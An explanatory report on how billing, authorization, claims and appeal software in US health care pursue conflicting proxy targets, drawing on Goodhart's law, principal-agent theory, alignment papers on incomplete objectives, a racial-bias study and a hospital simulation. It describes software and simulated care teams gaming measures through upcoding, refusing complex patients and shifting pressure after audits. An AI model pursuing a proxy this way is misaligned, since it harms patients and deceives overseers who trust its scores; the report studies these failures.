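# Conflicting Targets Among Automated Decision Systems in Health Care

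## How American health care is paid for and where automated systems enter

In the United States, insurers, hospitals, clinicians and patients each use their own software to document, bill, approve, deny and appeal medical care. Much of this software is now called artificial intelligence. Each system works towards a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for its owner's goal. For example, the target might be the number of denials reversed, when the goal is for patients to get the treatment they need. Two systems are in an incentive conflict when one does better on its target by making the other do worse. Most of these conflicts come from payment rules that predate the software.

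A payer is whoever pays for care, either an insurer or a public programme. A provider is a hospital, practice or clinician that delivers care and bills for it. The largest public programme is Medicare, the federal insurance for older people and some disabled people. It has two forms. In traditional Medicare, the government pays providers directly for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed sum per person, and the insurer pays the providers. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC) reports to Congress on the private plans every March. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) puts Medicare Advantage enrolment in 2025 at 34.9 million people, 55 percent of those eligible.

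### From the visit to the bill

A hypothetical 72-year-old woman in a Medicare Advantage plan, who has diabetes, sees her doctor about lower back pain. The doctor examines her, changes her diabetes medicine, and orders an MRI and physical therapy.

During a visit, an ambient scribe listens and drafts the clinical note, and it may suggest billing codes. The practice or its parent hospital pays for this software, whose value can be measured by time saved on paperwork and by revenue. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), which grew out of a closed workshop of hospital, insurer, technology, investment and government leaders, cites results for one vendor's scribe in terms of extra high-level visits and added revenue per provider per month.

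Those levels are the basis of payment for office visits. For a patient the practice already knows there are five. The clinician chooses levels 2 to 5 on one of two grounds, according to Palmetto GBA's *Physician Fee Schedule Payment for Office and Outpatient Evaluation and Management Visits*, a Medicare contractor's guidance: the total time the clinician spent on the patient that day, or the difficulty of the medical decisions. The American Academy of Family Physicians lists what counts towards difficulty, namely the number and complexity of the problems, the data the clinician has to review, and the risk of complications or death that goes with managing the patient. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2026) and the American Urological Association publish the national Medicare rates for office visits in 2026, before local adjustment:

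| Visit level | Decision making | Minutes | Medicare rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May not need a physician | – | $24.38 |
| 2 | Straightforward | 10–19 | $59.45 |
| 3 | Low | 20–29 | $95.19 |
| 4 | Moderate | 30–39 | $135.61 |
| 5 | High | 40–54 | $192.39 |

Medicare pays the practice $40.42, or 42 percent, more for a level 4 visit than for a level 3 visit. Private plans negotiate their own prices, so these rates are only a guide to what our patient's plan pays. If the doctor had typed a hurried note about the back pain alone, it might have supported level 3. A scribe's note that also records the diabetes and the new prescription may support level 4, which in this case would be the more accurate bill. If the note recorded a problem that the doctor never dealt with, the higher code would be upcoding, which means billing for more severity or complexity than the patient's condition or care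 supports. A payer cannot tell from the code alone whether a level 4 bill is accurate or upcoded.

Payment for hospital stays works the same way, with larger sums. Medicare pays a set rate per stay according to the patient's diagnosis group, which depends mainly on the principal diagnosis, any procedures and up to 24 secondary diagnoses. MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2025) counts 346 basic groups for 2026. Medicare divides most of them by whether the patient had a complication or accompanying illness and whether it was major, for a total of 772 groups. Each group has a weight that reflects how much its patients usually cost to treat. Medicare multiplies the weight by base rates of $6,753 for operating costs and $524 for capital, so each additional 0.1 in weight adds about $728 before other adjustments. A hospital's coding software searches the chart for secondary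 diagnoses that staff treated but did not list, and finding one can raise the payment without changing the cost of care.

Medicare's administrators have long known about this. In its guidance for fiscal 2020, HHS, the federal health department, described an adjustment to hospital rates that recoups money for changes in documentation and coding "that do not reflect real changes in case-mix".

### Approval, claim and appeal

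The MRI scan and the physical therapy may need prior authorization, a payer's approval that a provider must obtain before giving a treatment. Prior authorization is part of utilization review, in which a payer checks before, during or after treatment whether care was necessary and whether to pay for it. Requirements vary widely between insurers. The Peterson Health Technology Institute cites a count of more than 5,000 procedure codes that need prior authorization from at least one of four major insurers. Only 3 percent of those codes need it from all four. Each round of submission costs the plan an estimated $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30.

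The practice's authorization software pulls evidence from the medical record, drafts the argument that the care is necessary and fills in the plan's form. The practice wants approval at the first attempt. When the drug-benefit company Optum Rx tested such a system with the Cleveland Clinic, it reported fewer denials for missing information and fewer appeals.

The plan uses another system to sort incoming requests by complexity and support the decision, in some cases by recommending an answer. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) urge insurers to look beyond decision speed and approval and denial rates when they monitor such tools, which suggests that insurers usually watch those numbers. Our patient's scan meets the plan's written criteria and is approved at once. The therapy request, an example from the Peterson workshop, is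 for 18 sessions where the guideline supports 12, so the other six are in dispute.

Meanwhile, the practice has sent its claim, the request for payment for the visit. The plan's claims software can pay it, deny it or downcode it, which means changing the code to a cheaper one. Some plans now use algorithms to flag high-level visits when the code looks inconsistent with the note, or when the doctor bills that level more often than colleagues with similar patients. At Medicare's rates, cutting our visit from level 4 to level 3 saves the plan the $40.42 that the practice stood to gain. A higher level can also raise the patient's share of the bill.

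If the plan refuses the extra therapy, she or her doctor can appeal. Language software can write the appeal letter from her records, the plan's documents and clinical guidelines. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health-policy research organization KFF, describes services that offer this directly to patients, some for a fee. Providers can also buy software that predicts which denials an appeal is likely to reverse, so that staff can spend their time on those. Mello and colleagues warn that these predictions may be based on the insurer's past decisions, in which case an insurer that has always refused a treatment faces fewer appeals when it refuses again.

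In Medicare Advantage, patients and providers appeal only about 12 percent of prior authorization denials. Insurers fully or partly reverse 82 percent of the denials that are appealed, a share called the overturn rate. People presumably appeal the cases they expect to win, so it does not follow that 82 percent of all denials are wrong.

### What a fixed payment rewards

The plan's income matters as much as what it spends on services. Medicare expects to pay Medicare Advantage plans an average of $16,242 per person in 2026, and a plan's payment for our patient stays the same whether she has 12 sessions of therapy or 18. MedPAC describes this as an incentive to cut unnecessary services and offer more preventive ones. Both effects are plausible, because a plan that prevents a hospital stay keeps the money the stay would have cost. But the plan also keeps the money when it refuses a service the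 patient needed, because the payment formula does not distinguish between the two cases.

Most workers insured through an employer are in plans where the employer itself pays the claims and often hires an insurer to administer them. The insurer is then spending the employer's money, but it still has reason to hold spending down because the employer is paying it to do so.

A Medicare Advantage plan has a second interest, in diagnoses. MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2025) gives the formula. A plan submits a bid, its estimate of the cost of covering an average person, and Medicare compares the bid with a local benchmark. For a plan that bids below the benchmark, as nearly all do:

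payment = (bid × risk score) + rebate

rebate = 50, 65 or 70 percent of (risk-adjusted benchmark − bid)

The percentage depends on the plan's quality rating, and the plan must use the rebate for extra benefits for its members. The risk score estimates how much a person's care will cost compared with that of the average person in traditional Medicare. It rises with age, certain other characteristics, and diagnoses from the year before.

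MedPAC gives the example of an 80-year-old man in 2022. Medicare paid his plan $6,726 a year based on his age and sex, plus $1,284 for uncomplicated diabetes, for a total of $8,010. If the plan also reported vascular disease, the payment rose by $3,620 to $11,630. Medicare has since introduced a new risk model, so the amounts differ today, but each diagnosis on the model's list still adds to the payment.

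The line about diabetes in our patient's note therefore supports a higher charge to her plan for this year's visit and, as a diagnosis, a higher payment to the plan next year. The plan can dispute the visit level and still keep the diagnosis.

Competition adds to the pressure to record more diagnoses. In another of MedPAC's examples, two plans cover identical members at an expected cost of $900 per member per month. One plan records more diagnoses, so its average risk score is 1.03 and its monthly rebate is $52 per member. The other has a score of 0.97 and a rebate of $15. The first plan can therefore advertise better benefits without providing care more cheaply.

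Coding intensity is how severe or complex patients appear in the billing codes. MedPAC projects that in 2026 risk scores in Medicare Advantage will be about 10 percent higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. A mandatory reduction of 5.9 percent removes part of the gap, and the rest will cost Medicare about $22 billion. The estimate assumes that people of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status are on average equally ill in both forms of Medicare. It also doesn't show how much of the gap, if any, is due to software. Researchers found that risk scores were already growing faster in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare between 2008 and 2013. MedPAC's estimate of the gap has fallen from 17 percent in 2023, mostly because the new risk model drops or limits diagnoses that plans recorded unusually often.

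### Three kinds of software under one name

People in this dispute use "AI" to mean at least three different things. The oldest is rule-based software, which follows rules written by people, such as approving a scan if the record shows a certain diagnosis and a certain earlier treatment. Insurers have used such decision trees for years, and reviewers can read the rules and object to them. KFF mentions a Labor Department case against a large claims administrator over bulk automatic denials without individual review, but notes that the allegations did not necessarily involve AI.

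Developers fit a predictive model to past cases rather than writing a rule of this kind. The model then returns a score or a category for a new case, such as the probability that a request meets the criteria or that an appeal will succeed. If the past decisions were wrong, the model reproduces their errors. It also gives little explanation of why a particular request scored badly, which makes a denial based on that score hard to contest.

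Language models generate text and are used for ambient scribes and appeal letters. Their typical error is a fluent statement with no basis in the record. A language-model agent is software that lets such a model carry out several steps by itself, such as looking up a plan's policy, completing the form, submitting it and answering the plan's questions. Commercial products often mix the three, so the label "AI" on a denial or a bill gives very little information about how it was produced.

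### What each side wants the software for

Insurers defend review as a check on waste and on care that the evidence doesn't support, which can put patients at risk for no benefit. The Peterson workshop's report cites estimates that prior authorization lowers medical and drug spending by as much as 5 percent. Those savings would include the cost of any useful treatment that patients gave up on. Insurers also say they need protection from inflated bills. In March 2026, the Singapore news outlet CNA reported that Sarah London, chief executive of the insurer Centene, told investors that in some places patients who arrive at the emergency department with a fever "all of a sudden all have sepsis", a life-threatening condition.

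Hospitals give the opposite account. The finance chief of HCA Healthcare, the largest publicly traded hospital chain in the country, has described its AI tools as a response "to the growing denial and underpayment activities from the payers". Providers also say the tools reduce clerical work and capture diagnoses that busy clinicians fail to write down. The evidence on clerical work is thin. The Peterson Health Technology Institute estimates that AI scribes save about two hours per physician per year. The claim about missed diagnoses has better support. MedPAC, which has no commercial interest in the tools, finds that doctors in traditional Medicare tend to under-report diagnoses because Medicare mostly pays them by procedure. Some of the rise in coding is therefore probably real illness that used to go unrecorded.

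Payment depends on results to a small extent. Medicare can cut a hospital's base payments by up to 3 percent for excess readmissions, and it redistributes another 2 percent based on measures of outcomes, safety, patient experience and efficiency. Medicare Advantage plans earn bonuses based on quality ratings, although MedPAC considers the ratings a poor guide to quality. These incentives apply to whole hospitals and plans rather than to the software that handles a single note or request.

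The table lists the main systems. Owners seldom publish how they score their software, so some of the proxy objectives come from the metrics in the sources above and others are inferred from the payment rules.

| System | Owner | Proxy objective | Goal it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient scribe | Provider | Documentation time saved; revenue per clinician | An accurate record and more attention to the patient |
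| Coding software | Provider | Visit levels and complications captured | Payment that matches the care the patient needed |
| Authorization request software | Provider | Approvals at first attempt; fewer denials | Prompt access to necessary treatment |
| Authorization review software | Payer | Decision speed; approval and denial rates; cost per decision | Paying only for care that is necessary and safe |
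| Claims review and downcoding software | Payer | Spending avoided on submitted claims | A correct price for the service delivered |
| Diagnosis-finding software | Medicare Advantage plan | Risk score | Enough money to care for sicker members |
| Appeal software | Provider or patient | Denials reversed | Correction of wrongful denials |

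## Why systems that each meet their own target can leave the patient worse off

Software that meets its target can still harm a patient, for one of two reasons. The target may be a poor measure of what the software's owner wanted, in which case the owner loses too, and a better measure would fix the problem. Or the target may match the owner's wishes exactly, and the harm comes because those wishes conflict with someone else's, so changing the measure won't help.

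Suppose the health plan covering the 72-year-old woman with back pain scores its review software on spending avoided within the year. Her doctor asked for six more sessions of physical therapy than the guideline supports, and the software denies those six. Her back gets worse, and the plan pays for surgery the year after. The plan's own target has cost it money, and the plan would gladly switch to one that counted later costs.

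Now suppose the plan has made that switch, and its software forecasts every later cost correctly. Six more sessions would ease her pain but never save the plan anything, so the software recommends refusal. The practice wants to treat her and collect the fee, and its software, which is just as accurate about that goal, requests approval. Conscience, law and reputation give both owners some reason to care about her pain, and the conflict shrinks as they give it more weight. But with no measurement error left to correct on either side, getting them to do so would require changing what they want or the rules for paying them.

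### Targets that fail their owners

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people or systems optimize for it. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975 in a paper on British monetary policy. The name now covers several mechanisms, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts into four types.

The simplest, regressional Goodhart, needs nothing more than an imperfect measure. Write G for the goal and M for the measure, and suppose that

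M = G + noise

Choosing the cases with the highest M selects partly for high G and partly for noise that raised M. For example, suppose a plan flags doctors for billing too many high-level visits. Its score is the true amount of overbilling plus normally distributed noise, and the two vary equally. Doctors who score four points above average then overbill, on average, by only two points more than the typical doctor. This effect occurs with any imperfect measure, but a plan can account for it by discounting extreme scores, and doctors with high scores are still more likely than others to overbill.

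That reassurance depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same equation with different kinds of error. If the error is normally distributed, the effect stays weak. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge true values, M and G are negatively correlated among the top scores. A plan that selected only the most extreme scores would then be selecting errors. Theory can't determine which case applies to medical billing, though one garbled record can produce an extreme score.

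Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for extreme values of a measure reaches a range where the measure's usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a wind gauge reads too low above its design limit, so measured wind speed stops predicting damage in the worst storms. A health plan might notice that its cheaper clinics are generally better organized and steer members to the cheapest ones, but the very cheapest clinic may be cheap because it turns sick patients away.

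In causal Goodhart, the owner breaks the link between the measure and the goal by acting on the measure. A practice that wants prompt treatment for its patients might track the share of its requests that health plans approve at the first attempt. It can raise that share by telling its doctors to stop ordering treatments that plans often refuse, but its patients then get less care.

The fourth variant, adversarial Goodhart, involves a second party with goals of its own. When the owner pays for a good score, Manheim and Garrabrant call the result a cobra effect, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the reward. Medicare's risk scores are open to the same problem, because a plan can record more diagnoses without its members being any sicker. *Leveraging reimbursement strategies to guide value-based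 adoption and utilization of medical AI* (Venkatesh, Raza and colleagues, 2022) reports that Medicare's administrators also used patients' pain scores in setting hospital payments. A hospital could raise its score by prescribing more pills as well as by giving better care, and the administrators stopped using the scores this way as concern grew that the scores encouraged over-prescription of opioids.

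The two causes of harm overlap in this last variant. Medicare's risk score fails as a measure of illness because plans profit from its errors. If the score captured illness exactly, plans would gain nothing by searching charts for extra diagnoses, but they would still have a reason to refuse therapy.

### Rewarding the part that is easy to measure

A target can do damage even when it measures its part of the job perfectly. The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer (the principal) who hires a worker (the agent) for a job with several parts. The employer can measure only some of the parts, and the worker decides how to divide attention among them.

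In the two-task version, the agent puts effort t₁ into a measurable task and t₂ into one that nobody can measure. The effort costs the agent C(t₁, t₂) and brings the principal a benefit B(t₁, t₂). The principal sees a signal x, which is t₁ plus a random error with variance σ², and pays a wage of αx + β. The number α is the strength of the incentive. As long as the agent does some of both tasks, the best choice for it is

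α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets harder as the agent does more of it, C₁₂ measures how much work on one task makes the other harder, and r is the agent's dislike of risk.

In a made-up example, measurement is perfect, so σ² is zero and the denominator is 1, and B₁ and C₂₂ both equal 1. If the two tasks don't compete for attention, C₁₂ is 0 and the best α is 1, which pays the agent the full value of the measured work. If they do compete and C₁₂ is 0.5, the best α is 0.5 when the unmeasured task is as valuable as the measured one, and zero when it is twice as valuable. In that last case, the principal should pay nothing extra for the measured work, even though it is useful and perfectly measured, because any bonus would draw effort away from the more valuable task.

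Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and to focus on the basic skills tested. In the model, the critics are right if teachers do some of the unmeasured teaching without a bonus and the two kinds of teaching compete for their time. In another version, an agent can shift attention freely between the tasks, and the job is worthless without the unmeasured one. The best contract is then a flat fee, even if the agent doesn't mind risk.

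An insurer's medical reviewer has a job of this type. The insurer can count the cases the reviewer closes per hour, but it can't easily tell how carefully the reviewer read each record, so a bonus for speed partly rewards less careful reading. Besides flat pay, one remedy in the model is to split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Mello and colleagues recommend something close to this split. They want insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional assesses the complex ones without an AI-written summary of the file.

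Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that the result also applies to software, even though software doesn't have a limited stock of attention as a reviewer does. Their reason is that designers can write some parts of a job into a system's reward much more easily than others. For example, designers can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but they struggle to reward courtesy to other drivers, and a strong reward for the first can make the car less courteous. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such gaps as routine and largely unavoidable because designers can't foresee every situation, each extra detail costs money to build, and nobody has a working method for specifying some goals.

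"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" describes a difference between people and machines that matters for insurers. In its example, a worker is paid for each box she carries across a room, and her contract doesn't mention vases. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it because she expects blame, a bill or a bad conscience if she breaks it. A robot with the same reward knocks it over. Similarly, a nurse with a speed bonus might still stop over a record that shows the patient clearly getting worse, while review software with a speed target would not, unless someone had built that in. If so, an insurer could give its software a target that had worked tolerably well with human staff and get much worse decisions.

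### How bad an incomplete target can get

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, examine when an incomplete target leaves its owner worse off than having no system. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine a target that covers only some of them, and the attributes compete for limited resources. Their example is a website whose owner cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, but programs the ranking algorithm with only the first two. The site's value to its owner rises at first and then falls.

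Their arithmetic can be adapted to an insurer. Suppose a plan values four things equally: savings on wasteful care, quick decisions, members' access to care they need, and members' trust. Each has a score that can't go below zero, and because resources are limited, the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. The plan's software counts only savings and speed. One path it could take is this:

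| Stage | Savings and speed (each) | Access and trust (each) | Total the software counts | Total the plan values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The software's own total rises throughout. A trial that stopped midway would correctly show that the plan was better off with the software, because the loss comes later, as the same optimization continues.

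In this example the damage stops when access and trust reach zero. The paper's main theorem covers cases in which it can go further. Pick any level of value, however low. The machine will eventually drag the owner down to that level or below it if the following conditions hold:

- The owner values every attribute, and more of any attribute uses up resources.
- The target stays fixed, rises with every attribute it covers and leaves out at least one.
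- The machine keeps going until its score is as high as it can get, or grows without limit if there is no maximum.
- The set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as any given level is compact. Loosely, if the machine pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The compactness condition is both necessary and sufficient. Without it, the machine can pursue some incomplete target to the limit without this guaranteed loss. Given some technical assumptions, the condition holds when each further gain in an attribute is worth less relative to the resources it uses. This seems to describe health insurance fairly well, since cuts to wasteful care are worth a lot at first but hardly anything by the end.

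Other conditions fit less well. Insurers revise their software, courts and regulators step in, and members leave a plan that treats them badly, so the target doesn't stay fixed and the optimization doesn't run forever. The theorem is therefore better evidence of the risk's direction than of its size. It also concerns harm to the machine's owner. If a plan places no value on a member's access to care, the model doesn't count losing that access as a loss, and a system whose target included everything the plan values would sacrifice it just as readily.

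Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is to have the machine leave unchanged every attribute its target omits. It can then raise its score only by doing real good, but the list of those attributes is long and partly unknown. The second is for the owner to keep updating the target to cover whatever currently matters most. This is certain to help only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how quickly the owner reacts. An insurer that audited its software once a year while the software decided requests every minute would struggle to meet the second condition.

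### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Health systems buy prediction algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one that affected millions of patients. It predicted what each patient's care would cost, and health systems used the prediction as a measure of how ill the patient was.

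Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the researchers compared these risk scores with the health of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Among patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses.

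This happened because the algorithm's target was cost. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, and an algorithm that predicted spending correctly would still understate Black patients' needs. Scientific American adds that equal spending could also cover different kinds of care, because more of the spending on Black patients went on events such as emergency visits for complications of diabetes or high blood pressure.

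Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, their simulation replaced healthier patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The simulation estimated who would qualify under a fairer score but did not measure how much health the patients who missed out had lost.

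This algorithm went wrong without anyone gaming it. Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme covers such cases, in which a measure has several causes and the goal relates to only some of them. Spending depends on both illness and access to care, but the health systems wanted to know only about illness. A different target could therefore correct much of the problem. The researchers tried several alternative algorithms and judged them by how much they reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score. They then offered to help remove such bias from health care algorithms for free.

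The target was wrong for a health system that wanted to help its sickest patients, but fairly good for one that mainly wanted to reduce its future spending. In the second case, the interests of the Black patients who missed out conflicted with those of the health system, and better prediction would not have helped them.

### When the owners want different things

The position paper *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three settings in which AI agents interact. In collaborative settings the agents share one goal. In competitive settings each can succeed only if the others fail. In mixed-motive settings they work together while pursuing their own goals. Payers and providers are in a mixed-motive setting. Both save money when a clear-cut request goes through quickly, but in a dispute over six therapy sessions, whatever the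 payer saves is revenue the provider loses.

A payer and a provider can each act sensibly and both end up worse off. Suppose each decides whether to automate its side of the approval process. Each cell in the table gives the provider's gain, the payer's gain and the patient's wait for a decision. All the numbers are invented.

| | Payer works by hand | Payer automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider works by hand** | 10, 10, 8 days | 4, 13, 14 days |
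| **Provider automates** | 13, 4, 5 days | 7, 7, 12 days |

If the payer works by hand, the provider gets 13 by automating and 10 by not automating. If the payer automates, the provider gets 7 by automating and 4 by not automating. The provider gains 3 by automating in either case, and so does the payer. So both automate and get 7 each, although they would have had 10 each if neither had automated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The gains in the table are what the two owners want, not proxies for it, so neither can escape the dilemma by measuring its goal more accurately.

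The patient waits 12 days instead of 8. Both owners would make the same choices if the wait were 2 days, because neither one's gain depends on it. In practice, automation on both sides could well speed up decisions, for instance by approving routine requests immediately, but in this model that benefit to patients would be a side effect.

The table stops being a dilemma if automation saves enough clerical work that both sides get 12 when both automate. Each side then still automates, and both are better off than before, which is what many buyers of these tools hope for. The conclusion also weakens when the two sides deal with each other year after year, as hospitals and insurers do. Suppose each side works by hand until the other automates, then automates permanently. A side that automates first gains 3 in the first year and loses 3 in every year after that. Continuing to work by hand is better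 for a side if it values a gain next year more than half as much as the same gain now.

But a truce requires each side to know what the other is doing, and Mello and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI. Neither side is likely to give up automation altogether, so the realistic choice is how aggressively to use the software to contest the other side's position. Simulations such as Medi-Sim are an attempt to study such conflicts with less arbitrary numbers.

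### Why cheaper exchanges can cost more

The plan and the provider can both lose money if automation makes each round of a dispute cheaper but adds more rounds. The Peterson Health Technology Institute estimates that one round of a prior authorization request costs the two of them roughly $70 combined. Suppose one in five requests needs a second round, so the average request takes 1.2 rounds and costs $84. If automation halves the cost of a round to $35 but raises the average to 3 rounds, the average request costs $105.

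| | Cost per round | Rounds per request | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | $70 | 1.2 | $84 |
| Automated | $35 | 3 | $105 |

Only the cost per round comes from an estimate. The number of rounds and the halving are assumptions.

The number of rounds could grow because cheaper disputes make weaker cases worth pursuing. Suppose a payer cuts a visit from level 4 to level 3, which costs the practice $40.42 at Medicare's rates. If disputing the cut costs $25, the practice must win 62 percent of the time to break even. If it costs $12.50, the practice needs to win only 31 percent of the time. The same calculation applies when the payer decides which bills to question, so each side has reason to contest more cases and pursue them for longer.

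Total costs rise only if the number of rounds grows faster than the price per round falls. At $35 a round, the break-even point is 2.4 rounds. If automation cut the price by nine-tenths, to $7, three rounds would cost $21, and automation would cost more than manual work only if a request went through more than 12 rounds. Venkatesh and colleagues note that each additional use of an AI tool costs almost nothing, which makes a steep fall in price plausible. They also see this as a reason to design payments that discourage overuse. Refusals may stay more expensive than approvals, because many plans are legally required to have a medical professional review every denial. But this holds only if the professional spends time on the review, and Mello and colleagues describe growing concern that such reviews are not thorough enough.

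The main effect on the patient is a longer wait. If a round takes five days, 1.2 rounds take six days and 3 rounds take fifteen. To keep the wait at six days with 3 rounds, each round would have to take only two days. A plan or practice that tracked only its own administrative spending would miss this delay.

### Training on past denials

The two systems may also influence each other through the data they learn from. A developer building a model to predict whether a request is medically necessary needs past requests for which the right answer is known. An insurer's files contain requests and the insurer's decisions, but rarely an independent judgment of whether the patient needed the treatment, so a developer may treat the insurer's decisions as the right answers. If the insurer wrongly refused a treatment for years, a model trained this way learns those refusals as correct.

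The error can then reinforce itself. The model recommends denying similar requests, a reviewer under time pressure agrees, and the new denials become training data for the next version. Appeals could correct some errors, but patients and doctors appeal only a small share of denials. Mello and colleagues write that such systems can entrench past errors by treating historical denials as "true" signals of appropriateness.

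Providers' tools for predicting successful appeals also learn from insurers' past decisions. Suppose one insurer reverses its refusals of a certain scan fairly readily and another almost never does. The tool will recommend appealing the first insurer's refusals but not the second's, so the first insurer gets more appeals and pays for more scans. Mello and colleagues see this as a perverse incentive to keep denying coverage. The tool does its job well by saving the practice from hopeless appeals, and it would create this incentive even if its predictions were perfect.

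Tools that learn from which of their outputs staff accept can get worse over time. Some of the hospital staff who prepare insurance requests know little about how language models go wrong, and insurers' claims staff may know no more. If they accept a fluent but false statement, the tool learns from it as though it were right.

This argument rests on incentives and training methods, and no measurement yet shows how often the problem occurs or how many patients it affects. Mello and colleagues say there is little concrete evidence on how insurers and providers use such tools or how well the tools work. A direct test would have independent clinicians judge a sample of requests without seeing the insurer's decisions, then check whether successive versions of the model agree more or less with the clinicians' judgments.

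## Simulations, benchmark tests and constructed cases

Researchers can test 121 sets of incentives on a simulated hospital and record which patients it turns away under each, something they couldn't ask a real hospital to do. They can also give language-model agents a benchmark, a fixed set of scored test tasks, and watch how the agents submit a request, review one or pursue care for a patient. Both methods can show how things go wrong, but they can't measure how often that happens to real patients.

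### A simulated hospital

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, built a simulated hospital called Medi-Sim. An administrator sets the hospital's rules, such as how much the care teams gain from profit and from patients' health, how often auditors check billing codes, and how large the bonuses are. The teams can respond in five ways:

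- coding: report a patient as more complex than she is
- selection: accept some types of patient more readily than others
- delay: keep unattractive cases waiting
- effort: put more or less work into each treatment
- triage: decide whether to accept, postpone or refuse each patient, and whether to request a bed

Each simulated patient has a true complexity, which determines how much care she needs, and a coded complexity, which determines what the hospital receives for her. A team's behaviour depends on its utility, the quantity it tries to raise:

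U = α(Rev − C) + βH + θ·Bonus − ν[max(0, Load − Ē)]²

Rev is the team's revenue and C its costs, so α is the weight on profit. H is the health the team produces, weighted by β. Bonus is the team's share of a bonus pool, with a fixed weight θ. The last term is a penalty for fatigue, where Load is the team's workload and Ē is the most it can comfortably handle. Below that limit the penalty is zero. Above it, the penalty grows with the square of the excess, at a rate set by ν, so doubling the excess quadruples the penalty.

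Teams compete for the bonus pool on a performance score:

score = (w₁ × health) − (w₂ × waiting) − (w₃ × refusals) − (w₄ × cost)

Medi-Sim's standard weights are 1 for health, 0.5 each for waiting and refusals, and 0.3 for cost. The score includes true health, but it can still favour the wrong team because it also subtracts cost. In an invented example, a complex case yields health of 1.0 at a cost of 2, and a simple case yields 0.9 at a cost of 1. Leaving waiting and refusals aside, Medi-Sim's formula gives the complex case 0.4 and the simple one 0.6.

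Wang and colleagues varied α and β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives an 11 by 11 grid. They ran each combination 30 times with different random draws, for 200 periods per run. Four points on the grid show the main patterns:

| Incentives | α | β | Complex patients refused | Simple patients refused | Cases upcoded | Final funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 0 | 54.2% | 30.1% | 1.4% | 23 |
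| Mostly profit | 0.8 | 0.2 | 18.2% | 0.0% | 22.6% | 5,452 |
| Mostly quality | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.6% | 7.8% | 2.7% | 15 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15.7% | 0.2% | 8.0% | 3,487 |

When profit dominates, the teams accept every simple patient and refuse almost a fifth of the complex ones. When quality dominates, they refuse few patients of either kind, but they keep adding effort after it has stopped helping much, so the hospital nearly runs out of money. Across the whole grid, average health stayed between 0.95 and 1.02, while final funds ranged from 0.4 to 6,490. The health formula applies only to accepted patients, so any harm to the others has to be inferred from refusals and delays.

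The balanced setting led to much less upcoding than profit pressure did, but teams still postponed 29 percent of complex patients and only 1 percent of simple ones. The correlation between the performance score and true health was −0.659, on a scale from −1 to 1, so teams with higher scores tended to produce less health. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it costs money because bonuses are tied to the score.

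The correlation depended heavily on the incentives. It fell as low as −0.80 when teams put no weight on quality and little on profit, and was mildly positive, at most 0.24, when they put very high weight on quality. Larger bonuses made the correlation worse, lowering it from −0.447 to −0.839 in the balanced setting as the bonus pool rose from 0 to 15.

### How an audit moves the problem

When Wang and colleagues raised the audit rate for billing codes from the lowest to the highest level they tried, upcoding fell from 63.6 to 0.1 percent in the balanced setting and from 85.1 to 0.3 percent in the profit setting. But this reduction in upcoding more than doubled the teams' selection of simple patients.

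Wang and colleagues call this pressure migration, meaning that closing one route of gaming moves it to another. An audit makes it unprofitable to exaggerate a patient's complexity, but it leaves α in the utility formula unchanged. The team therefore still gains from profit and looks for it elsewhere, most obviously in patients who are cheap to treat. A payer that monitored only the codes would conclude that its audits had almost eliminated the problem, even though complex patients were finding it harder to be accepted for care.

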